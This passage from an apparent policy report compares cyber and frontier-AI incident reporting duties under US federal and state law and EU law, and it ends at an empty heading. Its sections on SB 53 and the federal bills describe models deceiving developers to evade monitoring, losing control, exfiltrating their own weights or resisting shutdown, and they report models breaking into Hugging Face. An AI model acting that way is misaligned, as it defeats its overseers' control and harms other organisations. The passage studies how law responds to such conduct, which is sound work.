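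The draft rule would make organisations keep their evidence for at least two years after their latest required report. This evidence includes logs, copies of computer memory, messages exchanged with the attacker, payment records and any forensic reports. Organisations wouldn't have to create records they don't already have.

The statute sets no fine for failing to report. Instead, it gives CISA a series of steps:

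1. If CISA has reason to believe that an organisation has failed to report, perhaps because of a news story, its director can ask the organisation for information.
2. If the organisation hasn't given an adequate answer after 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena. The director can't delegate this power.
3. If the organisation ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court to enforce it. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

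These steps don't apply to state and local governments. Under the draft, companies that sell to the government could also be suspended or debarred from federal contracts. Anyone who lies in a report could be prosecuted under the general law on false statements.

An organisation that reports an incident gets considerable legal protection. The public can't obtain the report under freedom of information laws. Nobody can sue the organisation for submitting the report or use the report as evidence in court. Federal, state and local governments can't regulate or punish the organisation using information obtained solely from the report. There is a narrow exception where a regulator accepts reports to CISA in place of reports made directly to it. The organisation also keeps any trade secret protection and legal privilege. The U.S. Code extends these protections to voluntary reports.

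The protection covers the report and anything written only to prepare it, but not the underlying facts. If patients sue the hospital over the attack, they can still demand its ordinary emails and server logs. The government can use reports for some purposes besides cyber defence, including prosecuting the attackers.

An organisation that waits for a subpoena loses most of this protection. CISA can pass the organisation's answers to prosecutors or regulators, who can use them against it. This gives companies some reason to report on time, but only if they think CISA would find out about the incident.

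### The unfinished rule

Congress required CISA to issue the final rule by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and its later target of May 2026. It had planned public meetings for March and April, but a lapse in Homeland Security's funding delayed them until June. More than 1,200 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

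September also passed without a final rule. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. CISA introduced a more detailed form on November 9, but it is voluntary for most organisations outside the federal government.

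The final rule may differ from the draft. Commenters complained that the draft covered too many companies, would send CISA too many reports of minor incidents and did too little to reduce overlap with other rules, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA has asked whether it should change or drop the size test. Neither CISA nor the White House can change the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, because Congress set them in the statute.

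### Whether it would cover a frontier developer

The draft would almost certainly cover the large American AI developers, even though AI is not one of the 16 sectors and none of the draft's listed categories names AI developers.

A frontier developer would fit best in the information technology sector, which CISA describes as ranging from small businesses to multinationals. When CISA published the draft, the small-business limit for software publishers was $47 million in annual receipts. A developer that meets the $500 million revenue threshold in the House's emergency shutdown bill would have more than ten times that amount.

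The large developers would probably meet the sector test too. It covers any company that knowingly provides information technology to the federal government, directly or through a reseller. Google sells software to federal agencies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sold them AI services. The company would have to report substantial incidents in any of its systems, including those unrelated to its government work. This test would stop applying if the company stopped selling to and supporting its federal customers. CISA also reads the test as covering services that host open-source code, if they know that the government uses them, so Hugging Face might have to report too.

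Some small laboratories could fall outside both tests. When CISA published the draft, many research companies counted as small businesses if they had no more than 1,000 employees. A well-funded laboratory with a few hundred researchers, no product and no federal customers could therefore qualify as small and still train a very capable model, whose weights might be well worth stealing.

If CISA drops the size test, whether the rule covers the larger developers would depend mainly on their sales to the federal government. Some might also be covered under a separate category in the draft rule, for makers of software with direct or privileged access to computing resources. An AI agent that runs commands on a customer's computer could plausibly count as such software. Fein and colleagues find it unclear whether the final rule will apply to companies outside the United States.

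Even a covered developer would have to report only substantial incidents in its own systems, which would exclude much of what developers disclosed in 2026.

### Other reporting duties

CIRCIA would add to existing and proposed reporting duties. The main ones for a technology company come from federal contracts, two European Union laws, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. The EU laws are the NIS2 Directive, which covers organisations in important sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers makers of hardware and software.

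| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Substantial incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | CISA | No, apart from anonymised findings |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Cyber incident that a listed company decides is material to investors | Four business days from that decision | SEC | Yes |
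| Pentagon contractor clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Incident affecting protected defence information, a contractor system that holds it, or critical support for the military | 72 hours from discovery | Pentagon | No |
| Federal contractor rule (proposed in 2023) | Actual or potential incident involving technology supplied to the government, or the systems used to provide it | 8 hours from discovery, then updates every 72 hours | CISA | No |
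| EU NIS2 Directive | Significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National authority or response team | Not automatically; authorities may inform the public |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since September 2026) | Vulnerability in a product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Not automatically; the maker must tell affected users |

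The SEC's rule serves investors, so it is the only one here that makes the report itself public. The filing deadline runs from when the company decides that a reasonable investor would consider the attack important, not from when it discovers the attack, but the company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, and it can omit technical details that would hinder the response. The attorney general can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The rule applies to publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not to privately held developers.

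The Pentagon's clause binds only companies that accept it in a contract. Its definition of an incident is broader than CIRCIA's because it includes potential harm to a system. About 72,000 contractors and subcontractors already report under the clause, and they would be the largest of CIRCIA's sector-based groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

The proposed contractor rule would extend a similar duty to companies that supply technology to any federal agency. They would have to report within eight hours of discovering that an incident may have occurred, by far the shortest deadline in the table. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final version for September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026).

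Both European laws divide the report into stages. The 24-hour warning can be very short and is mainly meant to alert the authorities. NIS2 covers incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption, and it lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. Its list of sectors includes cloud and data centre providers, but not AI developers as such.

Nearly all of these duties require a victim to report harm, or sometimes a risk of harm, to its own systems. This makes sense for a normal cyberattack, because the attacker won't report it and the victim has the evidence. The main exception is the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires a manufacturer to report when attackers exploit a flaw in its product, even if they only broke into its customers' systems. The manufacturer may be unharmed, but it knows the product best and can usually fix it. Even this duty is designed for cases where a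 malicious outsider exploits the flaw.

### How the duties overlap

Imagine a listed American software company with Pentagon contracts and customers in Europe. An intruder steals protected defence information from its network and plants malicious code in a product update. If the two pending American rules took effect as proposed, the company might have to:

- report to CISA within 8 hours as a federal contractor
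- send an early warning to European authorities within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72
- report to the Pentagon within 72 hours
- report to CISA again within 72 hours, under CIRCIA
- file a public notice with the SEC within four business days of deciding that the incident was material

These reporting deadlines start running at slightly different moments, and the reports require different information. The same few people often write the reports while trying to get the intruder out.

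The Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal cyber incident reporting requirements, in force or proposed, in its September 2023 report to Congress, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*. Of these, 45 were already in force, and 22 federal agencies administered them. The count excludes state and foreign laws.

CIRCIA set up a council of federal agencies to coordinate these requirements, but gave it no power to change another agency's rules. The 2023 report drew on the council's work and recommended that agencies adopt a common definition of a reportable incident where practicable. CISA used much of that definition in its draft, some of it word for word, and departed from the rest partly because CIRCIA required something different.

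The statute also lets an organisation skip its report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency "substantially similar" information within a similar time. Under the draft, CISA would first need a published agreement with that agency, and the agency would have to pass the report on before CISA's own deadline. Reports to state or European authorities would not qualify.

These conditions are hard to meet, and the draft named no existing requirement that satisfied them. An SEC filing is a poor candidate because it contains little technical detail and may arrive well after 72 hours. The Pentagon's clause looks more promising because it also sets a 72-hour deadline, but a contractor that reported after 71 hours could leave the Pentagon only one hour to forward the report. An agreement between CISA and the Pentagon would still be worth considerable effort because it could spare many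 contractors from reporting twice.

At the June meetings, participants asked CISA to align its rule with the SEC's requirements, the federal law on health data, and other rules. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to relaxing the "substantially similar" standard, according to Fein and colleagues. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the SEC and Pentagon duties will remain in force alongside CIRCIA.

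Overlapping reporting duties also weaken CIRCIA's legal protection. The ban on regulatory use applies only to information that a government body obtained solely through a report to CISA. If a company has to give the same facts to the SEC, the Pentagon or New York's financial regulator, the ban may not protect it from enforcement, according to Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations*. The protection was meant to make reporting easier, but it may be least useful to the companies with the most reporting duties.

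## Reporting duties already in law for frontier developers

The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require a frontier developer to report serious harm its model does to other people, even if nobody broke into the developer's systems. The EU's duty has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027.

### California's SB 53

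California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the law can apply to a company before it finishes its first one. A company that adapts somebody else's large model probably isn't a frontier developer unless its own computing passes the threshold.

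A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Many of the law's duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large developers. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined. A well-funded startup with a very capable model and hardly any revenue would therefore have to report, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't.

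Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with less of it could escape the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027. That review covers who counts as a frontier developer but not what counts as a reportable incident, which has drawn most of the criticism of the law.

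### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or someone changing them or copying them out, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
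- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour

The clauses on weights and on loss of control apply only if someone has died or been physically injured. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the weights clause wouldn't require the developer to tell the state until the theft had hurt someone. That injury might happen months later and in another country, through a copy the developer can't see.

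The clause on catastrophic risk doesn't require an injury, but its threshold is high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. An autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $200 million would apparently fall below the threshold.

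Only the clause on deception could cover a near miss, because the others require harm to have occurred. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this clause when it describes the law as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. But the clause may add little in practice. The developer has to conclude that its model deceived it, that the test it was running wasn't designed to produce deception, and that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer that doesn't want to report could find reasons to doubt any of these.

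SB 53's whistleblower rules define a critical safety incident more broadly than its reporting rules do. Under the whistleblower rules, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts if it leads to property damage or loss, even if the model isn't a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't add to what the company must report. The drafters either left property damage out of the reporting duty deliberately or failed to make the two definitions match.

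### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only when a critical safety incident poses imminent danger, although National Law Review describes it as applying when an incident involves death or serious injury. A developer has 15 days to report an incident that has killed someone but is clearly over. If a developer learned that someone had stolen its weights and planned to use them in an attack the next day, the theft wouldn't be a critical safety incident because nobody had been hurt yet. SB 53 therefore wouldn't require an urgent warning,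 though the developer would presumably call the FBI anyway.

The report can be very short. It needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but doesn't have to, whereas CIRCIA would require prompt supplements. Members of the public can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

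Large developers must also send the office a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The state could learn something about unreleased models from them even when nothing has gone wrong.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. However, SB 53 has no equivalent to CIRCIA's ban on using a report as evidence in court or as the basis for regulatory action, so a developer's lawyers would have good reason to keep the report as short as the law permits.

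A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. If a concealed incident became public, the damage to the developer's reputation would probably cost it more.

SB 53 also allows for federal reporting rules to replace its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and the state might receive no reports from it at all. Because guidance documents qualify, the federal standard could be a voluntary one. It would still bind any developer that had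 opted for it, since falling short would violate California law. CIRCIA's final rule would be a poor candidate, because it concerns harm to the reporting organisation's own systems. (SB 53 also gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.)

### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then rewrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

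Illinois did the same in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The weights clause in all three states therefore doesn't cover stolen weights that haven't yet hurt anyone.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
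| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
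| First public summary due | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

New York and Illinois give developers much less time than California. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, a developer's staff learn enough to reasonably believe that they lost control of a model and that it injured someone. The developer must report to Illinois by 9 a.m. on March 4, but has until March 16 to report to California. New York's law is slightly unclear because it gives 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from having grounds for a reasonable belief. Those grounds will usually come first, so a cautious developer would count from then. A developer that operates in all three states will probably prepare one report to meet the shortest deadline, so in practice it would report to California within 72 hours too.

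New York's choice of the Department of Financial Services to receive reports is a little surprising because it mainly regulates banks and insurers, though it has experience with cyber incident reports from those companies. The new office can write its own rules, and the law specifically lets it consider requiring more information after an incident, so it could require follow-up reports without new legislation. It might even try to require reports of lesser incidents, although a developer could argue that this went beyond the law. SB 53 gives California's office no comparable power.

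Both laws also make large developers register. Each developer must file a statement naming its main owners and three people officials can contact, and must pay a share of the cost of running the system. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. During an incident, the listed contacts could save officials from searching for the right person at a developer.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring independent audits. This requirement and the one to publish a safety framework both begin in 2028. Every year, an outside auditor must check whether a large developer complies with the part of the law on safety frameworks. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor should examine that process. But the duty to report incidents is in a different part of the law, and the audit doesn't have to establish whether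 the developer reported every reportable incident to the state.

The two states also set stricter conditions for accepting federal reports in place of state ones. New York requires a developer that follows a federal standard to send the state a copy of each report when it files with federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits like those in Illinois law.

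### No incident summaries yet

Each state must publish anonymised information about the incidents its officials have reviewed. California's first summary isn't due until January 2027, and no state appears to have published one early. Since the reports are confidential, outsiders have had little way to tell how many, if any, California received in the law's first year.

SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence, but a developer could have several alarming incidents in 2026 without having to report any of them, so an empty first summary wouldn't show that nothing went wrong that year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way around a dilemma: a government that regulates AI too early may lock in bad policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law trusts companies to manage their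 risks and lets the government check what they disclose. Ziosi and colleagues, some of whom have since moved to Anthropic and to the Office of Emergency Services, think California will still need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, and the Act has no revenue test.

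Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the reports.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

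- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's definition is much broader than the American one. A single serious injury is enough, as is serious property damage far below $1 billion. But the Act sets no number of days for "without undue delay", and its definition doesn't mention model weights.

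The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in both. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process that the Commission organised, and it came out in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets a deadline for the first report according to the kind of harm:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
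| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require a report. If a model attacks a power company and the developer doesn't connect the attack to its model for a month, the two-day deadline starts at the end of that month. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

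The Code gives developers two days to report a disruption to infrastructure and 10 days to report a death. These deadlines, and those for other harms, match the ones the AI Act sets for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. The Code adds its own five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. This deadline explicitly covers both theft by a person and a model copying out its own weights, and it applies even if no one has been hurt. Of the rules now in force for frontier developers, it is the only one that clearly requires a report when someone has stolen a model but hasn't yet used it.

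### What signing the Code changes

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to use some other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies, and the Commission has indicated that such companies can expect more requests for information. When the Commission fines a signatory, it has to take the company's commitments under the Code into account in setting the amount.

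OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to incident reporting. Meta refused to sign.

Signing probably matters most when model weights are stolen. A company that hasn't signed could argue that theft alone isn't a serious incident under the Act, because it hasn't yet led to any of the listed harms. The Commission might answer that losing such a valuable asset is itself serious harm to property. A signatory would have a hard time arguing that it needn't report the theft, because it has already agreed to do so within five days.

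The duty to report has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California, New York or Illinois. Models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

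The European rules may also have a gap for incidents involving unreleased models. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and it isn't clear how far this exempts such incidents. Signatories to the Code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope.

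### OpenAI's proposal to widen SB 53

OpenAI's request to California on August 21, 2026 also concerned unreleased models. A month earlier, the company had admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That incident hadn't triggered SB 53, according to Politico reporting summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

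OpenAI asked California to make two changes to its AI safety laws. The first would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The second would require stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing internal controls. Engadget quotes the request in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

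News reports tended to describe this, not quite accurately, as extending the law to models still in training. SB 53 already covers risks from a frontier model's development and internal use, and its reporting form has questions about internal use. There is a smaller gap for models partway through training, which might not have passed 10^26 operations yet. The bigger problem is that the law usually requires no report when an unreleased model breaks into another company without killing or injuring anyone.

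The proposal to require monitoring may be more useful than it sounds, because SB 53's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, and the reporting duty sets no standard for how hard developers must look for incidents. A duty to monitor would address slow detection, which caused most of the delay over the false police tip. But OpenAI's published language requires developers to watch for incidents and doesn't spell out a duty to tell the state what they find, so the legislature would also need to change the definition of a reportable incident.

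OpenAI had some credibility problems as an advocate for the law. It opposed California's earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the protections might be necessary, but that the proposal would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. The objection is weaker for SB 53 than for most regulation because few small companies can afford to train a model above the law's threshold, but it would be stronger if California lowered that threshold.

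OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislative session ended on August 31, and SB 53 apparently remains as Newsom signed it. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* lists no amendment to it among the major AI bills. Newsom did sign two related bills, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one on a state register of AI auditors. The requirements for auditors don't begin until 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

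On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to strengthen the law, including by adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to what companies must report, according to CalMatters. The recommendations, published on November 18, include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and a power for the state to order the emergency shutdown of a model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to pass a bill to widen reporting under SB 53. Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, so the next governor will probably decide whether to sign it.

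## The federal proposals

Several bills in Congress would create a federal version of these duties, but none has become law. Two House bills, Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would require frontier developers in general to report incidents to the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would put a duty only on the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Another, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would leave incident reporting voluntary.

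| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | S. 5601 | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that Commerce designates | Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that also meet a research spending test | Anyone who chooses to |
| Trigger | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, theft of weights or a credible attempt at it, some near misses | Theft of, access to or changes to weights; loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Material incidents affecting a model's security; anything that presents an acute national security risk | Confirmed or suspected safety and security incidents |
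| Clock | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours for acute risks; otherwise with each bid and at least every 90 days | None |
| Recipient | Commerce | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in; law enforcement for 24-hour reports | Pentagon | National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce |

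### Who decides which developers are covered

The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for its reporting duty in the statute, at the same 10^26 operations as the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Only its heavier duties depend on revenue. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for annual audits. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a government-licensed organisation to keep assessing its risks.

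The number in the statute lets a developer work out for itself whether the law applies, and no official has to act before the duty takes effect. But computing power may become a worse guide to danger over time, and a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but never lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The duty also applies only to incidents involving a frontier model, so a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a model below the threshold, even if it had also trained one above it.

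Moran's bill leaves the threshold to Commerce, which would have 180 days to write regulations designating developers and models. Commerce could base the threshold on capability instead of computing power. It could also designate a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model into something more dangerous, which would be useful for open-weight models.

This flexibility helps only if Commerce wants to use it. A department that disliked the law could set thresholds so high that hardly anyone had to report. The duty could also miss unreleased models, because it covers only models that Commerce has designated, and Commerce may not know that a research prototype exists. The regulations could solve this by automatically designating every model above some threshold. If Commerce had to name each model instead, the newest models would be the last to be covered.

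The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on emergency shutdown, also uses fixed thresholds, but it combines computing costs with $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory without a product would apparently fall outside it, though the FRONTIER Act would cover that laboratory once it began a large enough training run.

### What developers would have to report

The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement that most weakens the state laws. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any theft or alteration of them, and loss of control of a model, even if no one had been hurt. The other two triggers, catastrophic harm and deception by a model, stay close to the state versions.

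The bill doesn't define loss of control. A model that operates on the internet outside its developer's control for a week surely qualifies, but developers and the Commerce Department could easily disagree about one that reaches the internet from a test environment for a few seconds and does nothing there.

Moran's list of triggers is longer:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
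- theft of weights, an attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- evidence that a model can, "when unprompted", materially accelerate AI research, if the developer sees serious implications for security or safety
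- some near misses
- anything else that Commerce adds by regulation

Capabilities fit awkwardly into a law about incidents. The seven days begin when a developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability doesn't occur on a particular day, so the period would most naturally start with a test result. If most new frontier models can help with serious cyberattacks, Commerce would receive a report on nearly every one of them. The reports would work more like a register of dangerous models than a record of incidents, though they might give valuable warning of future threats.

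The trigger for AI research, by contrast, may be too narrow. Developers generally tell their models to do research, so the word "unprompted" could exclude most of the cases the drafters presumably had in mind.

The near-miss trigger covers only serious events that were reasonably likely to happen and that only luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented. Suppose a model is about to send working instructions for a nerve agent to a user who wants to make one. If the user's laptop battery dies first, the developer must report the near miss. If the developer's own filter blocks the answer, this trigger doesn't apply, because the safeguard worked. This keeps the number of reports down, but Commerce would hear less about safeguards that barely worked.

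Moran's bill exempts bad behaviour that a developer provokes in a test, but only if the test is designed to provoke that behaviour and is its only cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly after release. Developers can't be certain about the last condition, so a cautious one would probably report many test results.

### What happens to a report

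The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline matches the one in New York and Illinois. Moran's proposal allows up to seven days, but Commerce could set a shorter period for first reports and would have to require faster reporting of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

Moran's bill would also require more information from developers. They would have to describe the incident in detail, including any suspected attacker, security flaw or failed safeguard that they know of, and send supplements as they learned more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report would need only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, unless the under secretary requires more by regulation. A developer could amend its report but wouldn't have to.

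Under Moran's bill, Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Commerce could also share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to review every developer's report and could not publish anything about individual incidents, but would send Congress an anonymised summary each year from 2028.

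Neither bill requires Commerce to warn others who might be at risk, although CIRCIA requires CISA to do so. This omission is strange because warning other developers or potential victims is one of the best reasons to collect reports quickly. Commerce could still choose to issue warnings under either bill.

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew them by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring a prison sentence of up to ten years.

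An incident report could provide the evidence for such an order, but the bill doesn't require the under secretary to pass an alarming report on to the secretary. Only the licensed organisations that assess the largest developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk, and they would have 72 hours to do it.

### Confidentiality and penalties

Moran's bill would protect a report much as CIRCIA would, exempting it from freedom of information requests and barring courts and regulators from using it against the developer. Governments could still use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. The developer could still be held liable for the incident if someone proved the case from other information.

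The FRONTIER Act offers much less protection. Developers could report confidentially, and only officials with a need to know could see the reports. But the bill exempts only material from the independent assessments from freedom of information law, not incident reports. For those, a developer would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. Nothing in the bill stops a regulator or an opponent in court from using a report against the company that filed it. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue over violations of the bill's transparency and reporting duties.

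The weaker protection could make developers' lawyers more guarded about what goes into a report. But Moran's protections would let a developer admit to serious carelessness knowing that no regulator could act on the admission. Which drawback matters more probably depends on whether the government mainly wants to learn about incidents or to punish developers for them.

Both bills have larger penalties than the state laws, because each day of delay counts as a separate violation. A developer that reported ten days late could owe up to $10 million under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under Moran's bill. The federal penalties would also apply to small developers, whereas under the state laws only large ones can be fined for failing to report.

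Officials can penalize a developer for failing to report only if they find out about the failure. Moran's bill would let Commerce demand records, issue subpoenas and conduct investigations. The FRONTIER Act has no general subpoena power. Under that act, the under secretary could order a new assessment of one of the largest developers after an incident. For other developers, the under secretary would depend heavily on their own disclosures, their auditors' findings, or tips from the public.

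### Reporting as a condition of a contract

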